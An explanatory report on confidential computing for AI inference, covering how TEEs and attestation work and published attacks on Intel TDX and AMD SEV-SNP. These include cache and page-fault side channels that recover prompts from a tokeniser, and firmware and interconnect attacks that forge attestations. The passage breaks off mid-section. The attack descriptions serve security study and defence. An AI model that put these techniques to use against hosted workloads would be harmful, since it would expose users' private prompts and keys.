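# Attacks on trusted execution environments, and whether attestation makes cloud AI providers harder to attack

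## What do a trusted execution environment and attestation promise?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor or server whose memory should be unreadable to the machine's other software and its operator. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code and settings a TEE started with, and a remote client can check it. The field, called confidential computing, tries to protect data while a processor is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on plain data, and whoever controls the server can normally copy that data from memory.

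AI services still have to decrypt prompts to process them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it as too immature for AI at scale. A provider that wants to promise that it cannot read its customers' prompts therefore runs the model inside TEEs. This is called confidential inference, and some companies sell it as private inference. Researchers have repeatedly broken both the isolation and the attestation that TEEs are supposed to provide.

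### The path of one prompt

Suppose a doctor types a patient's history into a chat application that offers confidential inference. Before sending anything, the application asks the service for an attestation. It checks the attestation's signature and the chain of certificates behind it, up to a root certificate of the chip maker that the application already holds. It then compares the measurement in the attestation with a value that the provider has published. The measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings that the server loaded into the TEE, a short string that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The attestation also authenticates a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. If every check passes, the application encrypts the history to that key and sends it.

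The provider's network then carries a message that the provider cannot read. Code inside the TEE decrypts it, the model runs, and the answer goes back encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic contrast this with a simpler arrangement in which the provider decrypts the traffic on arrival and forwards the plain text to the TEE. The provider can then read the prompt, so the TEE can protect at most the model.

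The TEE shares its server with the host, meaning the hypervisor, firmware and operating system that run the server and its virtual machines. The hypervisor divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. In an ordinary cloud, it can read and write any memory, choose which physical memory each virtual machine's addresses map to, pause and copy the virtual machine, and control its devices (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). TEE designers assume that the host is hostile and try to stop it from reading the protected memory or altering it without detection. The host keeps its other powers, and no TEE guarantees that the host won't switch it off.

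Memory encryption and access rules together provide this protection. Data is unencrypted inside the processor package. The memory controller encrypts it on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that the hypervisor never receives. To enforce the access rules, AMD's hardware keeps a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, the page's owner and the address where the owner should find it. If the hypervisor swaps in a different page, the virtual machine gets a fault instead of the wrong data. Wilke, in a doctoral thesis on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, writes that access restrictions stop software attacks and encryption stops physical ones. On AMD chips, however, the table does not block the hypervisor from reading a protected page, so the encryption also has to keep the contents secret from software.

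There are two kinds of TEE. An enclave protects one program, or the sensitive part of one. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. The choice affects the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, explains that an enclave has a smaller TCB and so is easier to review. It adds that developers have to restructure their programs to run in an enclave, and that enclaves lack support for specialised hardware such as GPUs. A CVM runs existing software unchanged.

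Four products come up throughout the research:

- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) lets an application run selected code and data in an enclave that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) creates CVMs and shields their memory and execution from the hypervisor and the cloud administrator.
- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is AMD's technology for CVMs, with a separate memory key for each one and the page table described above.
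- NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the boundary of a CVM to the GPUs on which the model runs.

The GPU needs a CVM beside it to do this. The CVM encrypts prompts and commands and places them in an unprotected staging buffer, from which the GPU fetches them. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and NVIDIA now advertises a single security domain that spans a rack of 72 of its newer Rubin GPUs.

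Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell encrypts its memory, but it did not test this because no Blackwell machine in confidential mode was available. *CloakLM* (2026) says both Blackwell and the older Hopper generation keep memory in plaintext behind access controls, since encryption would slow every pass through the model. It is safer to assume the later account is right. In that case, software without permission cannot read a prompt in GPU memory, but anyone who could get at the memory chips could. That is hard in practice, because the chips sit in the same package as the GPU and there is no socket to tap.

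### How a chip builds an attestation

AMD's version is the easiest to follow, and Asad and colleagues go through it step by step. While the host loads a new CVM into memory, a small security processor on the same chip hashes it page by page. In outline,

$$D_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_i,\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the digest so far and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Every digest incorporates the one before it, so the final value, which is the measurement, changes if anybody alters a byte, moves a page or loads the pages in another order. In a typical launch it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the files needed for start-up and the kernel's settings. It does not cover what the machine later loads from a disk or a network. For that, the measured code has to verify each further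 piece before running it.

Once the CVM is running, it can request a report and may supply 64 bytes to include in it. The CVM generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in this field, which ties the key that will protect the doctor's prompt to this particular TEE. The field also incorporates a random number from the client, which shows that the report is new and not a replay. The security processor adds the measurement, the policy settings (such as whether debugging is allowed) and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, then signs the whole report with the attestation key.

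A processor signs attestations with a secret attestation key. AMD's chips derive this key from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture, mixed with the firmware versions, so the same chip signs with a different key after an update. In AMD's attestation chain, the company's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each attestation key. Intel's chain has an extra link. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that each platform has a Provisioning Certification Key, certified by Intel. An enclave written by Intel uses that key to certify the attestation keys that another enclave creates. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) points out that SGX and TDX both depend on the one certifying enclave. Anyone who extracts its key can create attestation keys and sign false attestations for machines with no protection.

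A valid signature shows only that some genuine chip produced the report. The client still has to compare the measurement, refuse machines in debug mode or with firmware that has known vulnerabilities, and confirm that the hash of the public key is correct. A published measurement means little until somebody connects it to source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build where possible, so that anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same bytes and therefore the same measurement. Otherwise, an outsider has to analyse the finished program or trust the builder.

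When all of this succeeds, the client knows that this code started on a genuine chip with this firmware. The client does not know whether the code is free of flaws, because a measurement only identifies a program, and a program with a backdoor also has a valid measurement. The client also does not know whether someone has taken over the program since it started. Nor can it rule out that the chip has been broken, because a stolen attestation key produces the same signatures as one that is still secret. The report also does not include the machine's location. AMD's reports can include an identifier for the individual chip, but this does not show whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or in somebody's garage.

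Attestation has gaps even in what it is meant to cover. ANSSI found that no cloud offering let customers audit the whole start-up chain of a CVM, partly because the cloud company often supplies the first firmware and does not release it for review. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Blackwell servers with several GPUs, the customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode but cannot yet attest the program that manages the links between them, or its routing tables.

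ANSSI goes further and says that a user can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service" that the provider runs. The claim seems too strong for a service that publishes its source code and lets clients check a reproducible measurement, because customers can then verify software they do not control. It is fair for a service that does neither, and for one where the checks are possible but nobody performs them.

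### What server chips gave up

The first version of SGX, which Intel sold in desktop and laptop chips, was built to withstand both hostile software and an attacker with probes on the memory wires. It offered freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. Encryption alone cannot guarantee this, because an attacker who cannot read a block of ciphertext can still record it and put it back later. The block will then decrypt correctly to the old value, such as an account balance from before a withdrawal.

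Client SGX prevented this with a tree of counters. Every write to protected memory advanced a counter for that block. Further counters authenticated those counters, and so on up to a top level inside the processor, where nobody could roll it back. The processor detected a replayed block because it no longer matched its counter. The counters were also an input to the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts.

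Enlarging the tree would have added too much overhead, since reading protected memory could mean fetching several levels of the tree first. Johnson and colleagues, all at Intel, compared ways to enlarge the protected area. Adding storage on the chip enlarged it only in proportion, while adding a level to the tree multiplied it by eight but increased memory traffic and took up more memory. Chuang and colleagues put the old limit at 512 MB, and Intel's support documentation gives 256 MB for server processors before the third Xeon Scalable generation. Starting from either figure, protecting a terabyte would have taken four more levels. Intel removed the tree instead, and the limit for server SGX rose to 1 TB on a machine with two processors.

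AES-XTS, an encryption mode also common for hard disks, replaced it. AES-XTS stores no counters and mixes in only the address, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that under a given key, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A 64-byte line of memory consists of four 16-byte blocks, and Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on its memory protections that an observer who can watch a block change over time can build a dictionary of its ciphertexts. If a block only ever holds "yes" or "no", the dictionary has two entries. AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic. Its newer chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a probe on the memory bus can still read it.

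Combining Intel's 2021 and 2026 accounts, the protection against a physical attacker looks like this:

| What the attacker attempts | Client SGX | Server SGX and TDX | Server SGX and TDX with optional integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | Protected | Partly: only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Partly, with the same limit |
| Altering memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
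| Replaying old memory | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Intel still rates all three protections as present against software attacks because it replaced the tree with other checks. A marker bit records whether each line of memory came from a protected write. At start-up, firmware also looks for aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same physical memory and could let software bypass the access rules. This start-up check cannot detect later changes to the hardware, and researchers have since used cheap devices on the memory bus to exploit both the repeating ciphertext and the lack of freshness protection.

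### Who might attack

Confidential computing never aimed at absolute security. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, wants access to a TEE's data to be "not an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever owns, operates or has hacked the platform. Whether that holds depends on the attacker's starting position. For an AI service, five attackers cover most of the ground:

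- A remote criminal begins outside, with stolen passwords or a software flaw, perhaps as a paying customer with a virtual machine on the same server, and tries to work up to control of the host.
- A rogue administrator already has that control, and can start, stop and modify workloads and read ordinary memory, but works from a keyboard.
- A technician with access to the racks can open a server, touch the memory modules and fit a device, though perhaps only for minutes and at the risk of somebody noticing.
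- The provider itself commands both the software and the hardware, has as much time as it likes, and usually writes the code inside the TEE as well.
- A state that can compel the provider can demand whatever the provider is able to do, possibly in secret, and some states could also put pressure on a chip maker.

Intel and AMD design their products to defend against remote criminals and rogue administrators. Both companies say their products do not defend against attacks on the memory bus, and Intel (2025) tells customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. Asad and colleagues observe that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so customers have to trust it to protect the hardware even though they distrust it as the hypervisor's operator. The threat model also excludes attackers who can access the chip maker's keys.

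ANSSI advises customers to switch on CVMs wherever they are available, because they make some attacks by other tenants and administrators harder. But it says customers who think their provider may be hostile should not rely on CVMs, and should instead find a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a place they control.

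## What can the host learn while the protections still work?

A hostile host can learn a lot about a CVM without decrypting its memory or forging an attestation. It still decides when the CVM runs, manages its physical memory and shares the processor's caches with it. This gives the host access to side channels, which leak secrets through observable effects such as timing or memory access patterns. Most side-channel attacks require control of the hypervisor but don't require opening the server.

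### Pages and cache lines

A program's memory accesses often depend on its data. When a program looks up a word in a table, it reads the part of the table that holds that word, so anyone who sees which part it reads learns something about the word. The host can watch these accesses by 4-kilobyte page or by 64-byte line, the unit in which the processor's caches store data.

To see which memory pages a CVM uses on an AMD processor, the hypervisor removes the CVM's access to them and lets it run. The CVM faults as soon as it touches one. The hypervisor records the page, restores access to that page only, and resumes the CVM until the next fault. This produces an ordered list of the pages the CVM used. Under Intel TDX, the hypervisor cannot access the relevant page tables, but it can still use Intel's trusted module to block a range of memory, a function that exists for tasks such as moving a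 running virtual machine. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used that function to build the same kind of list.

Caches give finer detail. In the classic method, Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times reading the data back. A slow read means the victim displaced some of it. The method is noisy because many addresses compete for the same part of the cache. Hornetz and colleagues found a cleaner signal on TDX. If the hypervisor reads a CVM's physical address without the right key, it gets only zeros, but the read takes longer when the CVM has recently used the cache line at that address. Reading an untouched line took about 350 clock cycles. On one Xeon, the read took over 150 cycles more if the CVM had read the line, and longer still if the CVM had written to it. Another variant needs no timer because it runs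 the read inside a hardware transaction, which fails if the CVM has the line in its cache.

The researchers tested three generations of Intel Xeon server processors, and all three leaked. As a benchmark, they attacked AES encryption 1,000 times, and the transaction variant of the attack succeeded every time, in 89 milliseconds on average. The benchmark recovers only part of the first byte of the key, from an old AES implementation that OpenSSL disables by default, so it shows how clean the signal is but is weak evidence about the safety of current encryption code.

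AMD's server processors also have quality-of-service features, which stop one virtual machine from using up the cache or memory bandwidth that others need. One feature measures how much data moves between cache and memory, in units of 64 bytes. In *A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels*, Neela, Fiedler and colleagues used such features to attack SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 4 processors. Their hypervisor monitored the CVM from a different core without having to pause it.

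The researchers mounted an attack on RSA encryption in which the attacker submits many altered messages, learns which decrypt to correctly formatted text, and eventually decrypts a message without the key. They also detected when a remote user of the CVM pressed a key, with an F1 score of up to 96%, and identified visits to 20 popular websites, with an F1 score of up to 72.1%. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected. When they didn't restrict the CVM's resources, the scores were 89.1% and 44.7%. Keystroke timing is a threat to remote desktops but matters less for a chat service, because the application normally sends a prompt only after the user has finished typing it.

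### One instruction at a time

Many instructions can run between two page faults. To see what they do, a hypervisor can set a timer that interrupts the CVM after a single instruction, inspect the caches, and resume. The SEV-Step tool does this on AMD processors. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX, but Google's review of TDX 1.5 lists two published side-channel attacks on it, TDXdown and TDXploit. The more recent, *TDXploit*, describes how to predict and manipulate the countermeasure well enough to take one reliable step every 3.7 milliseconds.

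That is about 270 instructions a second, so an attacker would first use page faults to find the short stretch of code worth stepping through. The researchers used a related cache attack to recover a full key from table-based AES after 8,986 encryptions. They combined the two techniques to extract the secret behind one-time login codes from a single trace.

*SKYFALL*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, takes data directly instead of inferring it from access patterns. AMD's first-level cache can hold a line in any of several slots. To save time, the processor guesses the slot from a short hash of the address, which other addresses can share, and checks the full address afterwards. The researchers found that the processor hashes physical addresses as well as the virtual addresses that software uses, so an attacker can choose a virtual address of its own that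 has the same hash as the physical address of a secret. The attacker's read then briefly picks up the secret from the wrong slot. The processor discards the result, but by then the secret has affected the timing of other instructions.

This attack works only if the secret is in the cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the hypervisor deliberately makes the CVM fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the CVM's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. In lab tests on AMD EPYC server processors, the researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the CVM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment with SEV-Step. That is plausible, but the experiment is stronger evidence of the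 leak than of an attacker's ability to steal the key without changing the kernel.

AMD treats SKYFALL as a flaw. It assigned the identifier CVE-2026-40671, lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November. A client should eventually be able to refuse machines whose attestation shows that they lack the fix. Clients have no such option for page faults and cache timing, which AMD does not regard as flaws.

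### Comparing ciphertexts

The hypervisor on an AMD machine can normally read a CVM's encrypted memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the hypervisor can detect when an old value returns to the same address. CipherLeaks was the first attack to use this against SEV-SNP. Whenever a CVM stopped, the processor saved its registers at a fixed address, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts and use it to break cryptographic code. AMD responded by mixing a fresh random value into the saved registers, but not into the rest of memory.

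AMD encrypts each 16-byte block $P$ roughly as

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $E_K$ is AES encryption with the CVM's key, $\oplus$ combines values bit by bit, and $T_a$ is a value that depends only on the block's address $a$. The same data therefore has different ciphertexts at different addresses, and early attackers could compare a block only with its own past contents. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, got past this limit. A hypervisor may ask AMD's security processor to move a CVM's pages, for instance to manage memory more efficiently, and the hardware then encrypts the contents again for the new address. The hypervisor can use this to test guesses:

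1. It sends the CVM a guess through an ordinary input channel, so that the guess ends up in the CVM's encrypted memory.
2. It moves the page with the guess to a chosen address and records the ciphertext.
3. It moves the page with the secret to the same address and records the ciphertext again.
4. If the two ciphertexts match, the guess was right.

Guessing a random 16-byte block this way would take $2^{127}$ attempts on average, which is infeasible. Schlüter and colleagues instead force a common copying instruction to proceed one byte at a time and guess each byte as it is written to memory. A byte has 256 possible values, so if the attacker knows what the block held before, the whole block takes at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses. They recovered passwords from two standard Linux programs, keys from the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, and the cookies that keep users logged in to a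 web server.

The researchers told AMD about Heracles in January 2025. In May, AMD published a firmware feature that restricts page moves. AMD described this as a feature update, not a response to the report. The restriction limits Heracles, but it also gives the hypervisor less freedom to manage memory. The hypervisor can still watch for repeated ciphertexts.

Ciphertext Hiding, which AMD introduced with its Zen 5 processors, addresses both problems by stopping the hypervisor from seeing the CVM's ciphertext. It should therefore block Heracles and the older software attacks on ciphertext. It does not stop SKYFALL or attacks that use page faults, cache timing, single-stepping or the bandwidth counters, since none of these depends on ciphertext. A device on the memory bus can also still record the ciphertext. Deployment may lag behind the hardware. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025)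 reported that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, did not yet support the feature.

### Prompts, answers and weights

Most of these experiments recovered keys, passwords or traces of what a user was doing, and few involved a language model. Keys still matter for confidential inference, because if the host could extract the private key that decrypts messages from the doctor's application, it could read the patient's history without watching the model. But none of these attacks took that key from an inference server.

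Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from a CVM. Language models work on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. A tokeniser converts the prompt into tokens by looking up each fragment in a table. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, a hash of the fragment selects a short list, and the tokeniser checks the entries in turn until it finds a match. The vocabulary and the hash function are public, so a host that can tell which entries the tokeniser checks can identify the fragment. Tokenisation usually happens on the CPU, so protecting the GPU does not prevent this.

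The attacker must first find the table in physical memory. It sends the service a prompt that repeats one token about ten times, then one that repeats it twice as often, then one that repeats a different token. A page that the CVM uses twice as much for the second prompt and not at all for the third probably holds the first token's entry. Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens, spread over 2,175 pages, and mapping them took about six hours. The map stays valid until the program restarts.

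After that, the host needs to watch each prompt only once. The researchers tested 500 questions from a public dataset and scored each result by

$$1 - \frac{d(P, P')}{\max(|P|, |P'|)}$$

where $P$ is the real prompt, $P'$ is the recovered one, and $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They used another language model to pick the prompt out of the raw output. In a second test, without that clean-up, they looked for personal details in 500 invented user profiles.

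| Result | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that leaked the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles that leaked the full card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenise a question while watched | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

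A user would hardly notice the delay. The test was easier than an attack on a commercial service, though. The CVM had a single core, and both models were small and ran on the CPU. A busy server may tokenise prompts from many people at once, which would mix their traces, but the study does not measure how much this would protect users. A larger model alone would add little protection, because the attack depends on the tokeniser and does not require the model's weights. A secret vocabulary would defeat the attack in its present form, but most fine-tuned models keep the public vocabulary of their base model.

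Reproducible builds make the attacker's preparation easier. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the published program on its own machine, in debug mode, and learn what each kind of input looks like from outside. The attacker still needs the victim's prompt to reach a machine it is watching, so an independent gateway that hides who sent each prompt makes it harder to target one person.

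There is less evidence on answers and weights. Hornetz and colleagues only sketch how to extend their method to a model's answers. Schlüter and colleagues cite earlier research in which ciphertext patterns leaked the inputs and weights of neural networks, but none of the experiments above recovered a language model's weights from a TEE. Weights are far larger than prompts, so they would take much longer to extract. Zhang and colleagues sent data out of a CVM at 497 kilobits per second, using the attacker's own code inside the CVM to signal deliberately to the hypervisor. Even at that rate, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take almost 19 days, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second.

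Researchers have found more ways to recover text outside TEEs. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used the processor's caches to expose both the input and the output of models running on a local machine. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes another cache attack that leaks tokens. Neither attack would necessarily work against a CVM, but TEEs don't remove the shared caches that both attacks rely on.

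Some leaks do not require control of the host. Inference servers often keep the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows how another customer can exploit this difference by extending a guess at someone else's prompt piece by piece and timing the server's response to each attempt. A confidential service that shares such a cache between customers would have the same weakness, because any client can time a reply. An observer on the network can also see the size and timing of encrypted packets, and memory encryption and attestation do not change that. If a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token unless the service adds padding.

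### Whose problem is it?

Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude leaks through page tables and caches from the threat models of their CVMs. When Neela and colleagues reported their attacks, AMD replied that they were out of scope. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), its bulletin on the study, advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and, where appropriate, to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* and AMD's *SNPeek*, its replies to those two papers, give the same advice. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement, similarly says that software inside the TEE can mitigate this type of attack if developers follow Intel's guidance.

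Constant-time code takes the same steps and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. Writing it is practical for cryptography, where the sensitive code is short and specialists have studied it for decades. Zhang and colleagues call it impractical for general software. An inference server falls in between. The large matrix multiplications in a standard model follow much the same pattern for any prompt of a given length, so most of the difficulty is in the surrounding code that handles text.

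Hornetz and colleagues built a fix for the tokeniser by putting Llama 3.2's vocabulary in a data-oblivious map, a table designed so that every lookup produces the same pattern of accesses. On a desktop processor, lookups took between 53 and 369 times as long as with an ordinary table, but each still took only microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds per token, a 10,000-token prompt would need a tenth of a second. Limiting entries to 32 bytes speeds up the map but excludes 3,976 long tokens, which made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. These results suggest that an AI company could protect its tokeniser without adding much delay.

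The rest of the server is harder to protect. The code that turns output tokens back into text, the prompt cache and any content filter can all have data-dependent behaviour, and developers would have to find and fix every case. On AMD processors, even constant-time, oblivious code may still leak through ciphertext. Zhang and colleagues found such a leak in a database lookup written this way, so the software defence also needs Ciphertext Hiding.

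Researchers also keep finding new signals. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* describes GhostFetch, which exploits the circuitry that loads data before a program requests it. According to AMD, another attack, PowerHooK, recovers bytes of an AES key from the processor's power consumption. Power consumption can depend on the values a processor handles, so a fixed pattern of memory accesses does not always hide them.

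Intel gives a CVM no way to disable the function the host uses to block and unblock its memory, even when the CVM does not need to move between machines. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that software inside the CVM could watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, but they did not test this.

The customer can do even less, because the AI provider writes the software inside the CVM. A customer can use attestation to check for an oblivious tokeniser only if the provider publishes its source code with a reproducible build and somebody reads the code. Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI of their findings in November 2025.

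## Can software alone break the isolation or forge the attestation?

An attacker can break a TEE's isolation and forge its attestation with software alone, without opening the server. Side-channel attacks leave the TEE's protections running, but in 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich used software to disable the isolation of AMD SEV-SNP, which let the host read and change a CVM's memory directly. They also got AMD processors to sign attestations for code that the CVM was not running.

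### What SEV-SNP relies on

The hypervisor runs on a chip's main cores, so AMD gives the most sensitive jobs to the security processor, a small Arm core that runs only firmware signed by AMD. It starts before the main cores, sets the memory encryption keys, measures CVMs, and signs attestations.

The security processor also fills in the table of page owners, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table. The hardware checks this table whenever a core or a device accesses memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, so some of its entries have to protect the pages that hold it. Until the security processor has written those entries, the table cannot block the hypervisor from those pages. AMD uses temporary barriers until then, but they left a short window that *RMPocalypse*, an attack from October 2025, exploited. Overwriting 8 bytes during start-up was enough to compromise the whole table.

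AMD assembles its server processors from several smaller pieces of silicon. An on-chip network called Infinity Fabric carries requests between the cores, the memory, the security processor and devices such as graphics cards. The network uses routing rules to determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware, known as the BIOS or UEFI, programs some of these rules. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted because the motherboard maker or the cloud provider controls it, and relies on the security processor to check those rules.

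The ETH Zurich researchers call their attacks on this network "interconnect corruption attacks", or XCA. On their project site, also named XCA, they attribute the weakness to a gap between the network's design for performance and the requirements of security.

### One page of records

For each CVM, the security processor keeps a page of records, including the measurement and policy settings. It encrypts this page, but the encryption does not detect changes. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) points out that only the ownership table stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page. A hypervisor that gets past the table can attack the CVM in two ways.

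It can turn on debug mode, which lets the host ask the security processor to decrypt the CVM's memory. Clients should refuse a CVM that starts in debug mode, but the attacker changes the setting after the client has checked the attestation. The attacker does not have the encryption key and so cannot write a chosen value, but any change to the ciphertext scrambles the 16-byte block that contains the setting. The debug bit then has a 50% chance of coming out as "on", so the expected number of attempts is

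$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2$$

In 1,006 experiments, the attack needed an average of 1.97 attempts and took 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM cannot detect the failed attempts.

The hypervisor can also forge an attestation by replacing the measurement, an attack that worked every time it was tried. It copies the encrypted measurement of a CVM that runs the genuine software into the records of a CVM that runs something else. The security processor then signs the false measurement with its real attestation key.

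Suppose the doctor's application from the earlier example connects to such a machine. Every check passes, so the application encrypts the patient's history and sends it to a CVM that could be saving every prompt. A reproducible build would not help, because the CVM is not running the published code.

The researchers tested their attacks on their own CVMs, not on an AI service. But someone who can read all of a CVM's memory doesn't need to know how a particular tokeniser works.

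### Four attacks on one network

Fabricked stops the security processor's writes from reaching the ownership table. Infinity Fabric applies the routing rules for memory to memory requests from the main cores, but Schlüter and colleagues found that it checks the rules for devices first when a request comes from the security processor. The motherboard firmware is supposed to have these rules locked before the operating system starts, but AMD's firmware did not verify that they were locked. A malicious host could leave them unlocked and then route the table's addresses to a device that did not exist. Infinity Fabric then discarded the security processor's writes, and start-up finished without an error. The table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand.

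To defend against this, the security processor kept its own map of memory and checked that the table did not overlap with any device. The check did not stop the attack because the attacker changed the routing rules, and the map did not reflect the change.

BreakFAST redirects the security processor's accesses instead of discarding them. Infinity Fabric includes a control network through which components can change one another's settings. Each request carries a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0, while the main cores have level 7 and so cannot change sensitive settings such as the memory controller's. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde used the security processor as a "confused deputy", a component that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

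A hypervisor may instruct the security processor to perform certain operations on a CVM's memory. The researchers made the addresses involved overlap with those of an on-chip component, so when the security processor tried to access memory, the on-chip network sent the access to the component's settings with the highest privilege. They used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of CVM memory, so that any device under the hypervisor's control could read and write there. Their attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

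AMD (2026) says in its bulletin that one of the two underlying flaws could also let an attacker run code on the security processor. That would be worse than the debug and attestation attacks the researchers demonstrated.

In *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), requests go to the right place but return out-of-date data. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, so the copy in main memory may be old. Coherence hardware normally checks the caches and supplies the latest version. Some devices may skip this check to save time, and Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that makes the security processor skip it too. AMD had not documented the setting for its server processors. The researchers found it with the help of Linux driver files for a 2017 AMD graphics chip, which uses the same kind of network.

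With the check off, the security processor can read an old value from memory while a core holds a newer one. It can also write a new value that a core later overwrites with older data from its cache. The researchers used this to replace a CVM's page of records. They then enabled debug mode, inserted their own code into the CVM and biased the random number generator of its Linux kernel. CacheWarp had exploited a similar problem in 2023. In that attack, the hypervisor used an instruction that discards cached data, and the CVM went back to old values.

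Like Fabricked, XCA's *Mior* (2026) reroutes the security processor's writes to keep it from setting up the ownership table, but Mior sends them to a real device instead of nowhere. According to The Hacker News, the team used a graphics card's memory because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return the correct values. Start-up then finished normally, but part of the real table remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. It also worked with Ciphertext Hiding turned on.

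| | Attacker must control | Tested on | Success rate | Disclosure | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Zen 5 | 100% for forged attestation; about two tries for debug mode | Reported August 2025, public April 2026 | Firmware for Zen 3 to Zen 5, November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% | Reported September 2025, public May 2026 | Platform firmware |
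| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% | Reported September 2025, conference paper August 2026 | Security advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts for debug mode | Public November 2026 | Security processor firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026) both say that AMD accepted the flaws as in scope. AMD responded differently to cache and page-fault leaks.

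A rogue administrator, or a remote criminal who has taken over the hypervisor, could carry out BreakFAST and Staleus. Fabricked and Mior are harder for both attackers, because these attacks also require modified motherboard firmware and have to be in place when SEV-SNP starts. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker. But SEV-SNP does not require this, and cloud providers often have custom motherboards, so the provider itself could get around the restriction. The extra device Mior needs is probably the smallest obstacle, since AI servers already contain GPUs.

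The researchers ran all four sets of experiments on their own hardware. Schlüter and colleagues decided not to test Fabricked on a rented cloud machine, because cloud companies restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have ruined the machine. The attacks therefore show what SEV-SNP fails to prevent, but not how hard it would be to get past a particular cloud company's other defences.

### Corrupting a calculation from the next thread

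StackWarp, published in January 2026, makes a CVM calculate incorrectly without touching the ownership table or reading the CVM's memory. Many processors run two threads on each core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading or hyperthreading, and the two threads share much of the core's circuitry. A CVM can run on one thread while the hypervisor runs its own code on the other.

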